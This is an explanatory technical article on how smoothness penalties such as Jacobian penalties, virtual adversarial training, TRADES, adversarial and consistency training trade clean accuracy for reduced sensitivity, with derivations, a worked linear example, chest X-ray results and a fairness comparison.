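# The accuracy cost of smoothness regularisation

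## What is a smoothness penalty, and what counts as its accuracy cost?

Smoothness regularisation trains a machine-learning model so that small or irrelevant changes to an input change its output only a little. It adds a smoothness penalty to the training objective, which grows with the size of those output changes. Because training must now balance accuracy against smoothness, the model may give fewer correct answers on unaltered inputs than it would have without the penalty, and this drop is the accuracy cost. Measured costs range from below zero, where the penalty improved accuracy, to ten percentage points or more. They depend on the strength of the penalty, whether the feature it suppresses carries information about the right answer, the amount of training data, the model's capacity, and which other model is used for comparison.

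A chest X-ray classifier, for example, takes an image and returns a probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the *task loss*, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, while models that predict a quantity usually use squared error. A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

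Low X-ray doses make a radiograph grainy, and the detector's electronics also add noise. Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation*, simulated both kinds of noise on test images for networks trained on clean ones. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the networks had to tell pneumothorax from atelectasis, two kinds of lung collapse, the heaviest grain lowered the average AUC from 0.737 to 0.382. That setting is a stress test that leaves about ten photons per pixel, far below a normal clinical dose.

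Grain of this sort is a *nuisance*, a factor in the input that the designer does not want the output to depend on. It carries no information about disease, but other nuisances do. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that a network could identify the hospital system from the radiograph alone in more than 99.9% of cases at the two larger sites. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from one site and 1.2% of those from the other, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 at a third hospital. A penalty that removed the hospital's traces would therefore remove information that helps on the original test set, even though the designer does not want the network to use it.

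The accuracy cost depends on how much information a nuisance adds about the label once the rest of the input is known, which correlation with the label doesn't quite measure. Suppose one scanner serves mostly sicker patients, but the lungs in the image are already enough to determine the diagnosis. The scanner then correlates with the label but adds no information beyond what the lungs show.

*Sensitivity* is how far the output, or the model's internal representation of the image, moves when the input changes slightly. The task loss has no term for it. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) trained a chest X-ray classifier in the ordinary way and measured 85.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% after adding Gaussian noise. Measuring the accuracy cost of a penalty on sensitivity requires a second model trained without the penalty, called the *reference model*.

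### From input noise to a gradient penalty

The oldest way to make a model less sensitive is to add random noise to the training inputs without changing the labels. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that this amounts to a smoothness penalty, and the derivation explains most later work.

Take a model f with one numerical output and squared error as its task loss. Add to the input x a random vector ξ whose components have mean zero, variance η² and no correlation with one another. Up to second order, Taylor's formula gives

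f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂ᵢf + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf,

where ∂ᵢf is the derivative of the output with respect to the i-th input. Subtract the label y, square the result, and drop everything beyond second order in the noise:

(f − y)² + 2(f − y) Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂ᵢf + (Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂ᵢf)² + (f − y) Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf.

Now average over the noise. The second term vanishes, because the noise has mean zero. In the last two terms only the pairs with i = j survive, and each of them contributes η²:

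(f − y)² + η² Σᵢ (∂ᵢf)² + η² (f − y) Σᵢ ∂ᵢ²f.

The first term is the ordinary task loss and the second is the squared length of the gradient. The third involves the curvature of f. It can be negative without limit, which makes it useless as a penalty in its own right. (Bishop prints it with an extra factor of one half. The general formula in Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, half the noise variance times the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, gives the coefficient above.)

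Bishop's main point is that the curvature term drops out near a good fit. Averaged over the labels that can occur at a given x, the factor f − y becomes f(x) − E[y | x], the gap between the prediction and the mean label. Without noise the best predictor is exactly that mean, and with noise it differs from the mean by an amount of order η². The curvature term is then η² times something of order η², which is negligible when η is small. What remains is

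task loss + η² Σᵢ (∂ᵢf)².

Individual errors f − y can be arbitrarily large, as long as their average at each x is small. The argument holds only if the noise is small, there is plenty of data, and the model is flexible enough to come close to the mean label. If the model underfits badly, the curvature term remains.

Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that the noise variance η² acts as the *penalty weight* λ, the number that multiplies a penalty before it is added to the task loss. They add that noise training flattens the function at the training points, whereas a regulariser in the textbook sense usually flattens it everywhere. For a linear model the second derivatives are zero, so the equivalence is exact at any noise level, and the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients, as in ridge regression.

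For a classifier that outputs a probability p and is trained with cross-entropy, Bishop obtains a slightly different penalty, (η²/2) Σᵢ (∂ᵢp)² / (p(1 − p)). This equals (η²/2) p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of the logit, the raw score that the model converts into p. For a given logit gradient, the penalty is therefore largest where the classifier is undecided and shrinks as it becomes more confident.

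### The main forms of the penalty

With several outputs, the derivatives form a matrix, the *Jacobian* J(x), whose entry in row c and column i is the derivative of output c with respect to input i. The sum of its squared entries, ‖J(x)‖², replaces the squared gradient. Penalising this sum directly is one of several smoothness penalties. In the table, L is the task loss for one example, E is an average over the data, φ(x) is the model's internal representation of x, and δ is a change to the input no larger than the *radius* ε.

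| Form | What training minimises | Input changes | Acts on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian penalty | E[ L(f(x), y) + λ‖J(x)‖² ] | average, very small | outputs or representation |
| Virtual adversarial training | E[ L(f(x), y) + λ max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ] | worst case | outputs |
| TRADES | E[ L(f(x), y) + λ max L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ] | worst case | outputs |
| Adversarial training | E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ] | worst case | outputs, through the loss |
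| Consistency training | E[ L(f(x), y) + λ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² ], or the same with f | usually average, over chosen pairs x, x′ | representation or outputs |

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, apply the Jacobian penalty to the logits. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, which is slow with a thousand classes, so they estimate its size from a single random combination of the outputs. Training a small digit classifier this way took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training.

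Miyato and colleagues introduced virtual adversarial training, which searches for the small change to an input that most alters the model's own prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced a similar method, TRADES, and derived it from a bound on the error under attack. In practice the two differ mainly in the search. Virtual adversarial training usually uses one quick approximation of the worst direction, while TRADES takes several gradient steps (ten in the experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs). Neither penalty needs the label, so both can use unlabelled data. In the TRADES paper λ divides the penalty, so 1/λ there corresponds to λ in the table.

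Adversarial training replaces each training input with the version within radius ε that raises the loss most. It has no separate penalty and no λ, so ε alone sets its strength. Its objective still equals the task loss plus the increase caused by the worst change. For a small radius, if each pixel can change by at most ε, that increase is about ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is again a gradient penalty, but on the first power of the gradient rather than the square.

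Consistency training penalises differences in a model's output or internal activity between two versions of an input that the designer supplies, such as the same radiograph with and without noise. When the second version is x + δ with small Gaussian δ, the representation moves by roughly Jδ, where J is now the Jacobian of the representation, and the average of ‖Jδ‖² is η²‖J‖². Consistency training with small noise is therefore approximately a Jacobian penalty. When the two versions are far apart, as with images from two different scanners, the Taylor expansion no longer applies, and the penalty acts on the whole difference between the two outputs or representations.

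The noise can be larger in some directions than in others. If the changes δ have covariance matrix Σ, the same calculation gives the trace of JᵀJΣ, which weights each input direction by how far the changes move along it. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) builds on this form. Setting Σ proportional to the identity matrix gives an *isotropic penalty*, which treats every direction alike. A *matched penalty* sets Σ to the covariance of the nuisance and does not penalise the other directions.

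Average and worst-case penalties can differ greatly for the same model. If the input has a thousand dimensions and the output responds to only one of them, with slope 1, then a change of length ε in a random direction moves the output by a squared distance of ε²/1000 on average. The worst change of that length moves it by a squared distance of ε², so a penalty on the worst-case squared change is a thousand times as large as a penalty on the average.

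A smoothness penalty on a model's representation can shrink without any change in the model's behaviour, and so without any loss of accuracy. Dividing every internal activity by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the outputs exactly the same but reduces the squared Jacobian at the representation a hundredfold. Implementations prevent this by fixing the length of the representation or by limiting how steeply the later layers can respond.

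### Measuring the cost

The accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of the reference model minus that of the penalised model, in percentage points. It is negative when the penalty improves clean accuracy. It differs from the gap between a single model's clean accuracy and its *robust accuracy*, which is the share of correct answers when each input is given the worst change within the radius. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the permitted changes include leaving the input as it is.

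Much hangs on the choice of reference. Rajput trained four versions of the chest X-ray classifier, one run each:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task loss only | 85.9% | 62.5% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Task loss on clean and noisy copies | 91.3% | 90.6% |
| The same, plus a consistency penalty on the representation | 91.3% | 90.7% |

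The consistency penalty has an accuracy cost of −5.4 points relative to the first row, which is a large gain. Its accuracy cost relative to the third row is zero, and it adds almost no accuracy under noise either. The third row is the fairer reference for the penalty term alone because it differs only in that term. But by Bishop's argument, training on noisy copies is itself a smoothness penalty on the outputs, so the first row is the right reference for the total accuracy cost of smoothness.

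A fall in accuracy is also different from a rise in task loss, and much of the theory concerns only the loss. Accuracy depends only on which side of the decision threshold each prediction falls, while the loss also depends on how far the prediction is from the threshold. If all the logits of a two-class model are halved, a correct prediction made with probability 0.9 drops to 0.75 and its cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.29, but every decision stays the same. The derivatives of the logits are halved too, so the model is smoother by the Jacobian measure and the accuracy cost is zero.

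Accuracy can also fall sharply while the loss barely changes. Suppose 56% of the cases in some group are positive and nothing in the input distinguishes them from the rest. The best model gives every case in the group a probability of 0.56 and is right 56% of the time. A model that gives them a probability just below 0.5 is right 44% of the time, which is 12 points lower, but its average cross-entropy is only about 0.01 bits higher. The mismatch can't get much worse than this. Zhang and colleagues use a bound from earlier statistical theory that limits how far a classifier's error can exceed the best possible error, given its excess loss. For logistic loss, this limit is roughly proportional to the square root of the excess loss when that excess is small. A small rise in loss can therefore cause only a fairly small fall in accuracy, but the fall need not be proportional to the rise.

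### A running example

The smallest model that contains all these ingredients has two inputs, a signal s and a nuisance n, and a numerical label

y = s + ρn + e.

The signal and the nuisance are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The label noise e is independent of both, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The parameter ρ sets how informative the nuisance is about the label. For an X-ray, s is what the lungs show and n is the traces of the scanner. Here ρ is zero for plain sensor grain and positive when the scanner provides information about the patient that the lungs do not. Rajput uses a version with many signal and nuisance dimensions.

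The predictor is linear, as + bn, and training chooses a and b. Its error is (1 − a)s + (ρ − b)n + e, and since the three parts are independent, the expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + (ρ − b)² + σ².

The loss reaches its minimum, σ², at a = 1 and b = ρ. These values give the *Bayes-optimal predictor*, the one with the lowest possible expected loss for the given data distribution, and it uses the nuisance whenever ρ is not zero. The Jacobian is (a, b), so an isotropic penalty adds λ(a² + b²) to the loss and a matched penalty adds λb². Because the label is a number and not a class, the accuracy cost in this example is the increase in expected squared error above σ². Converting it to percentage points of accuracy would require a threshold on y.

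## Why does a weak penalty cost so little task loss?

Successful training on the task loss alone ends at a point where the loss has zero slope, so a small step in any direction barely changes the loss. The smoothness penalty usually has a nonzero slope there, because training did not minimise it. A small step can therefore lower the penalty noticeably while barely raising the task loss.

To put numbers on this, let L be the average task loss, P the penalty, and θ* the parameters at which L is lowest. For a small step d away from θ*,

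L(θ* + d) ≈ L(θ*) + ½dᵀHd,

P(θ* + d) ≈ P(θ*) + gᵀd.

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the loss and describes how sharply it curves in each direction. The vector g is the gradient of the penalty. The first line has no linear term because the slope of L at θ* is zero. Penalised training minimises ½dᵀHd + λgᵀd, and setting the derivative to zero gives d = −λH⁻¹g. Substituting this step back in gives

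rise in task loss ≈ ½λ²gᵀH⁻¹g,

fall in penalty ≈ λgᵀH⁻¹g.

Halving λ halves the fall in the penalty but quarters the rise in the loss. The factor gᵀH⁻¹g depends on the model and the data and can be hard to compute, but it appears in both lines and cancels in their ratio. Each unit of penalty removed therefore raises the task loss by about λ/2 units, whatever the model.

The factor of one half comes from averaging. At the penalised minimum the slopes of the two terms balance, so reducing the penalty slightly further would raise task loss by λ times the reduction. This rate starts at zero at the unpenalised minimum, so its average over the whole path is about λ/2.

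A cruder bound does not require calculus. The penalised model minimises L + λP, so this sum is no larger for it than for the reference model. The rise in task loss is therefore at most λ times the fall in penalty. The bound holds for any λ and any shape of loss, provided both training runs reach their global minima.

The quantity that acts as λ differs between methods. In Bishop's noise training it is the noise variance η², so the rise in task loss is roughly proportional to η⁴, and halving the noise's standard deviation cuts the rise about sixteenfold. In adversarial training with a small radius ε, it is ε itself, so halving the radius cuts the rise about fourfold. These scalings depend on a Taylor approximation of the penalty. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) checks such an approximation for dropout noise, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training. The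 approximation was accurate through most of training and became slightly less accurate as the model's predictions became very confident.

### The running example in numbers

In the two-input model, a matched penalty λb² leaves the signal coefficient at a = 1. The nuisance coefficient b minimises (ρ − b)² + λb², which gives

b = ρ/(1 + λ), rise in task loss = ρ²λ²/(1 + λ)².

When ρ = 0.3, the penalty can raise the task loss by at most ρ² = 0.09, the increase from removing the nuisance altogether, which happens only as λ goes to infinity.

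| λ | b | Fall in b² | Rise in task loss | Small-λ estimate of the rise | Rise per unit of penalty removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.297 | 2% | 0.000009 | 0.000009 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.273 | 17% | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 56% | 0.0100 | 0.0225 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 99% | 0.0744 | 9.0000 | 0.83 |

At λ = 0.1 the squared coefficient falls by 17% and the task loss rises by less than one hundredth of its ceiling, while at λ = 1 the coefficient's square falls by 75% and the loss rises by a quarter of the ceiling. Raising λ from 1 to 10 removes another 24 percentage points and adds 0.052 to the loss, more than twice the increase that came with the first 75%. The task loss added per unit of reduction in the squared coefficient is exactly λ/(2 + λ), which is close to λ/2 only when λ is well below 2.

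### The same arithmetic in robust optimisation

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) reach the same result in a different setting in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. A decision-maker has a limited record of past outcomes and must choose, say, how much stock to order. Ordinary optimisation picks the decision with the best average reward on the record. Distributionally robust optimisation lets an imaginary adversary reweight the record to make each decision look worse, then picks the decision that does best after the reweighting. A parameter δ controls how lightly the reweighting is penalised, and δ = 0 gives the ordinary method.

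For small δ, the worst-case reward is approximately the average reward minus a multiple of its variance. The variance is therefore the penalty and the multiple is its weight, which equals δ/2 when relative entropy measures the reweighting, as in the experiments by Gotoh and colleagues. They also prove that the expected reward falls at a rate proportional to the variance as the adversary gets more freedom to reweight the data. The variance thus measures sensitivity to errors in the assumed data distribution, whereas a Jacobian penalty concerns changes to a single input.

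Their main result is that, with unlimited data, the variance of the reward falls in proportion to δ and its mean falls in proportion to δ². Dividing the fall in the mean by the fall in the variance gives a loss of δ/4 in the mean per unit of variance removed, which is half the penalty weight, as in the derivation above. With a finite record of n outcomes, the mean also changes by a small term proportional to δ/n. This term can be positive or negative, so a little robustness sometimes raises the average reward.

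Gotoh and colleagues also estimate the trade-off from real data. They resample the original data with replacement to create many bootstrap data sets, fit a decision to each, and score each decision on the original data. In their portfolio problem, an investor divides money among ten industries using only 50 monthly returns, and the reward is an exponential utility of the return.

Raising δ to about 5 reduced the variance substantially relative to the loss in mean reward. Further increases removed less variance and lowered the mean more, so a value between 2 and 5 was judged reasonable. Setting δ from a conventional confidence level, such as 90% or 95%, typically gives a much larger value, which can make the decisions very conservative.

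Choosing δ by the bootstrap mean alone, as people usually tune a penalty weight, makes the penalty too weak. For this portfolio, it would have given δ = 0 and no reduction in variance. The mean is so flat near zero that it is a poor guide to how strong the penalty should be.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, limit the adversary's reweighting with a cap instead of a penalty. If the cap is r/n, the worst-case loss is approximately the average loss plus √(2r/n) times its standard deviation. The solution shifts by order √(r/n), and the expected loss rises by order r/n. This increase is linear in r but, as before, quadratic in the weight on the standard deviation, √(2r/n), so whether it is "second order" depends on which parameter is meant.

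A flat minimum also limits how much a penalty can reduce task loss. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the expected excess loss of a broad class of regularised and robust methods with that of plain optimisation on the sample. Unless a method builds in correct outside information, it leaves the leading term of that excess unchanged as the sample grows and can improve only smaller terms.

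### When λ is not small

The table shows the short formula going badly wrong at λ = 10, where it gives 9 and the truth is 0.0744. It ignores the curvature of the penalty itself. If K is the matrix of second derivatives of P, the better step is

d = −λ(H + λK)⁻¹g.

Spokoiny (2026) proves in *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization* that this is exact at every λ when the loss and the penalty are both quadratic. In the running example, H and K both equal 2 in the direction of b, which gives the factor 1 + λ. λ is small when λK is small compared with H, so λ = 0.1 may be weak for one model and strong for another.

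For other smooth functions, Spokoiny bounds the error in the predicted shift, provided the curvature does not change too much along it. With a single parameter, this means that the third derivative of the penalised loss, multiplied by the length of the predicted shift, is at most three eighths of the second derivative. The true shift is then at most four thirds of the predicted one, and the prediction error shrinks with the square of the predicted shift. The theorem bounds the shift d and the penalised objective. The rise in task loss is then ½dᵀHd to leading order.

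These bounds require the task loss to have a unique minimum and the penalised loss to be strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The losses of deep networks generally meet neither condition, so for them the derivation applies at best near one solution.

When the loss is quadratic and the penalty convex, the short formula never underestimates the increase in task loss, because the penalty's curvature shortens the step. But penalties are often not convex in the parameters. Duchi and Namkoong plot a simple example, the standard deviation of the absolute error |θ − X| when X is one of five integers with equal probability. The curve has several local minima. With such a penalty, K can be negative in some directions, making the true step longer than the short formula predicts, and the best penalised solution can jump from one local minimum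 of the penalised objective to another as λ increases. The cruder bound still holds after such a jump, but λ/2 may not.

### Flat directions and kinks

If H is diagonal, with curvature hᵢ in direction i, the short formula is a sum of the terms λ²gᵢ²/(2hᵢ). Where the loss is nearly flat, hᵢ is close to zero and the estimate becomes far larger than the actual increase in task loss. Along an exactly flat direction, the model can move until the penalty stops falling without changing the task loss. The rescaling of internal activities in the previous section follows such a direction, reducing the penalty a hundredfold while the outputs stay the same.

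Between these extremes, the loss might rise with the fourth power of the distance from its minimum. Minimising t⁴ − λgt then gives a rise in loss proportional to λ^(4/3), which is much larger than λ² for small λ. But the penalty also falls by more than in the quadratic case, and the loss rises by only λ/4 per unit of penalty removed, which is less than in the quadratic case. If the loss rises as the p-th power of the distance, with p above 1, and the penalty is linear near the minimum, the rise in loss per unit of penalty removed is λ/p.

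If a network has more parameters than its training data can determine, moving the parameters in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged on every training image may still alter the predictions on new ones. The expected loss on new images can then rise or fall in proportion to the size of the step.

If the loss has a sharp corner at its minimum, the first reduction in the penalty no longer comes with a negligible rise in loss. Suppose we replace (ρ − b)² in the running example with |ρ − b| and set ρ = 0.3. The penalty λb² then has no effect until λ passes 1.67, so below that value there is neither added loss nor smoothing. At λ = 2 the coefficient b has dropped to 0.25, the loss has risen by 0.05 and b² has fallen by 0.0275, which is a rise in loss of about 1.8 per unit reduction in b².

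Averaging over data often removes kinks in the reward. In the stock-ordering example from Gotoh and colleagues, the reward has a kink where the order equals demand, but demand varies continuously, so the expected reward is a smooth function of the order. In simulations with 10, 30 and 50 past demands, a small δ still greatly reduced the variance and hardly changed the mean.

The penalty can also have a kink. *An integrated perspective of robustness in regression* (Okuno, 2024) derives the unsquared gradient penalty that adversarial training implies for regression, and this penalty has a corner where the gradient is zero. The simplest version in the running example is the penalty λ|b|. It gives b = 0.3 − λ/2 and raises the loss by λ²/4, which is an average of exactly λ/2 per unit of reduction in |b| for as long as b is positive. At λ = 0.6 the coefficient reaches zero and the loss reaches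 its ceiling of 0.09. A moderate weight on an unsquared penalty can therefore bring the coefficient to zero, which would take an infinite weight on a squared one.

### When training stops early

So far we have assumed that the reference model is at the minimum of the task loss. If training stops before reaching the minimum, the loss still has a slope s, and a step d changes the loss by sᵀd plus the quadratic term, so the change is first order in λ.

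Suppose gradient descent on the running example starts at b = 0 and takes ten steps of size 0.1. It reaches b = 0.268 without a penalty and 0.250 with λ = 0.1. The penalty lowers the squared coefficient by 13% and raises the task loss by 0.0015, about twice the rise at full convergence, where the squared coefficient fell by 17%. The task loss therefore rises by 0.16 per unit of penalty removed. This exceeds λ, which the cruder bound would rule out if both models had converged. Here the unpenalised model had not yet reached the best value of b, and the penalty kept the other model further from it.

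The slope can also have the opposite sign. If a small, unrepresentative sample had given the reference model b = 0.35, above the best value of 0.3, the same pull towards zero would have lowered the expected loss.

### From task loss to accuracy

Accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the decision threshold. Suppose the reference model's probabilities are correct and a weak penalty shifts them by an amount of order λ. Only decisions for cases with probabilities within about λ of one half can flip. In these cases both answers are almost equally likely to be right, so each flip lowers expected accuracy by only an amount of order λ. If the cases are spread evenly around the threshold, the share that flips is also of order λ. The total drop in accuracy is the product of the two, so it is of order λ², the same as the increase in task loss.

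The cases may instead bunch together. In one group of patients, for example, the lungs alone might indicate a 46% chance of pneumonia, while traces of the scanner raise that figure by ten points for half of the group and lower it by ten points for the other half. The best model assigns 56% to the upper half and 36% to the lower half. Training with squared error and a matched penalty shrinks the scanner's contribution from 10 points to 10/(1 + λ). The upper half stays above 50% until λ = 1.5, so accuracy does not change before then. Just beyond that value, the model's answer flips for every patient in the upper half, and accuracy in the group drops from 60% to 54%. The squared error rises smoothly through the same point, where its total increase is 0.0036.

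In this example, the penalty had to be fairly strong to reduce accuracy, because the model's probabilities were correct, so the groups where a flipped prediction would lose the most accuracy were far from the threshold. If a model wrongly assigns 51% to a group in which 90% of the patients are ill, a very weak penalty can push the whole group below the threshold. Accuracy in the group then falls from 90% to 10%, with hardly any change in the task loss.

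## What does it cost to remove a nuisance completely?

In the running example, a matched penalty can raise the task loss by at most ρ², the cost of ignoring the nuisance n altogether. For any loss and any data distribution, this ceiling is

cost of ignoring n = (lowest expected loss using s alone) − (lowest expected loss using s and n).

This gap cannot be negative, because a predictor with both inputs can always ignore n. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) calls the same gap "excess minimum risk" when the second predictor sees only a degraded copy of the input. If a penalty improves accuracy in an experiment, the improvement must come from something the formula leaves out, such as a small training set, a model too simple to reach the best predictor, or test data from a different distribution.

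With squared error the best prediction is the mean label, and the cost becomes the average squared distance between two means:

E[ (E[y | s, n] − E[y | s])² ].

In the running example the means are s + ρn and s. They differ by ρn, whose average square is ρ².

With log loss, the general form of cross-entropy, the lowest expected loss is the entropy of the label given the inputs. The cost is then

H(y | s) − H(y | s, n) = I(n; y | s),

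the conditional mutual information, which measures how much n reduces the uncertainty about y once s is known. If the nuisance and the label noise in the running example are Gaussian, this equals ½ log₂(1 + ρ²/σ²) bits.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, trace the general formula to DeGroot (1962) and ask which losses make it a consistent measure of relevance. They require that merging outcomes never raises the measured benefit of n, as long as the merged outcomes reveal as much about n as the originals. When the label has three or more possible values, only mutual information meets this condition, up to a constant factor. A family of measures meets it when the label has two values, so for a yes-or-no diagnosis the condition does not determine a single unit for the cost.

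Removing a nuisance completely loses no accuracy if the nuisance is like the scanner that serves mostly sicker patients but adds no information beyond what the lungs show. In the running example, suppose y = s + e, and n has a correlation of 0.5 with s but no further connection to y. The best predictor is then s, whether or not it can use n. Rajput calls this case *screening*. He uses *direct influence* for the case where n still adds information once s is known, and removing it reduces accuracy.

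### The same cost in different units

The running example becomes a classification task if the model predicts only whether y is positive. Two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. With ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the best prediction from both inputs, s + 0.3n, has a correlation of 0.902 with y and gets the sign right 85.8% of the time. The signal alone has a correlation of 0.864 with y and gets the sign right 83.2% of the time, so removing the nuisance completely lowers accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

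Over the same step, the squared error rises 36%, from 0.25 to 0.34. The two predictors give different signs in only 9.3% of cases, and the one that uses n is right in 64% of those. In the other cases they give the same sign, so their accuracy is the same.

Label noise changes this picture a great deal. In every row below, ρ is 0.3 and ignoring n raises the squared error by exactly 0.09.

| Label noise σ | Rise in squared error | Information lost | Accuracy with n | Accuracy without n | Accuracy cost |
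| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 900% | 1.66 bits | 97.0% | 90.3% | 6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.22 bits | 85.8% | 83.2% | 2.6 points |
| 2 | 2% | 0.016 bits | 65.3% | 64.6% | 0.7 points |

The percentage rise in loss can also make the damage look smaller than the drop in accuracy does. In the previous section's group of patients, removing the scanner's contribution lowered accuracy from 60% to 54%, but raised the squared error of the probabilities by only 4%, from 0.238 to 0.248, and the log loss by 3%, from 0.966 to 0.995 bits. Whether the damage looks small therefore depends on how it is measured, and neither loss nor accuracy always makes it look smaller.

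### The sensitivity that the best predictor keeps

Rajput proves the ρ² result for a version of the running example with many signal and nuisance dimensions, where the label depends on one direction of each. The result applies to a predictor that drops n and leaves the signal unchanged. Rajput mainly trains with an isotropic penalty, which also shrinks the response to s. Applying such a penalty to the output of the running example with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.3 raises the squared error by 0.27, three times ρ², even though it removes only half of the coefficient on n.

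Rajput extends the cost to other proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises by reporting the true probabilities. Each rule has its own measure of distance between probability distributions, and the cost is the average distance between the label's distribution given s and n and its distribution given s alone. For log loss this is again I(n; y | s). (Rajput's appendix prints I(n; y | x), which would be zero because the input x already contains n.) Rajput describes the cost as of order ρ² for these losses too, but the constant factor depends on the data. In the table above, the information lost varies a hundredfold at the same ρ.

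The paper's main theorem concerns how much sensitivity to n remains in a model trained on the task loss alone. Split the model into an encoder, which produces the representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction. Assume the decoder has steepness at most L, meaning that a movement of one unit in the representation moves the prediction by at most L units. The predictor with the lowest squared error is s + ρn, which moves by ρ when n moves by one unit, so the representation must move by at least ρ/L on average. If Gaussian noise of variance η² is added to the input, the average squared movement of the representation is therefore, to leading order in η,

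at least η²ρ²/L².

More data or a larger network does not lower this floor, because it follows from the form of the best predictor. A model can go below it only by accepting a higher task loss or using a steeper decoder. ρ² determines both the floor and how much the task loss rises when the nuisance is removed completely, so the loss rises most for the nuisances to which a loss-minimising model must be most sensitive. Under screening there is no floor, because the best predictor does not use n.

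The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, independence between signal and nuisance, a linear relation to the label, squared error, and a model that reaches the best predictor. For other scoring rules, Rajput gives a scaling argument with unspecified constants and calls it qualitative. Even in the linear case, the floor is a weak bound on total movement under noise, because the best predictor must also respond to s with slope 1. By the same reasoning, the total is at least η²(1 + ρ²)/L².

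The floor is even looser on a real network. For a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, Rajput reports a gap between the bound and the measurements of a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the appendix lists a ratio of 1,758 for one direction. Rajput estimated the nuisance directions from the gradients of the loss after removing the five strongest signal directions. The strongest nuisance direction accounted for 1.5% of the representation's total movement under noise, and the top fifty together accounted for 26%. Rajput therefore treats the theorem as evidence that some sensitivity must remain, and does not use it to predict how much.

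### Hiding a group attribute

Research on fairness has produced similar lower bounds for models whose predictions must not reveal a person's group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, study classifiers that give positive predictions at the same rate in two groups, a condition known as demographic parity. Any classifier built on a representation that contains no information about the group satisfies this condition. They prove that, under demographic parity, the error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates, the share of each group whose true label is positive.

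Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the base rate by no more than the error rate, because every extra or missing positive prediction is an error. If two groups have the same share of positive predictions, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the base rates of pneumonia at two hospital systems were 34.2% and 1.2%. A classifier that flags the same share of patients at both would have error rates adding up to at least 33 percentage points, so at least one hospital system would have an error rate of 16.5% or more. When the base rates are equal, the lower bound on the combined error rates is zero.

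This is a lower bound on the error itself, whereas the accuracy cost is the increase in error over a reference model, which also makes errors. Zhao and Gordon's experiment illustrates the difference. They used 1994 US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. A second network was trained to infer gender from the first network's representation, and a penalty trained the first network to prevent this. When parity is only approximate, the lower bound is the difference in base rates minus the remaining difference in rates of positive predictions.

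| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions | Lower bound on the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

Even exact parity would raise the bound only to 19.7%, which the unpenalised network already exceeded, so the theorem alone does not show that parity had to reduce accuracy here. Measured accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a weight of 5, which removed most of the difference between the groups. Raising the weight to 50 removed only another 0.4 points of the difference and lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points.

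Requiring equal error rates in the two groups, instead of equal rates of positive predictions, avoids the conflict with base rates. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier satisfies this requirement even when the base rates differ.

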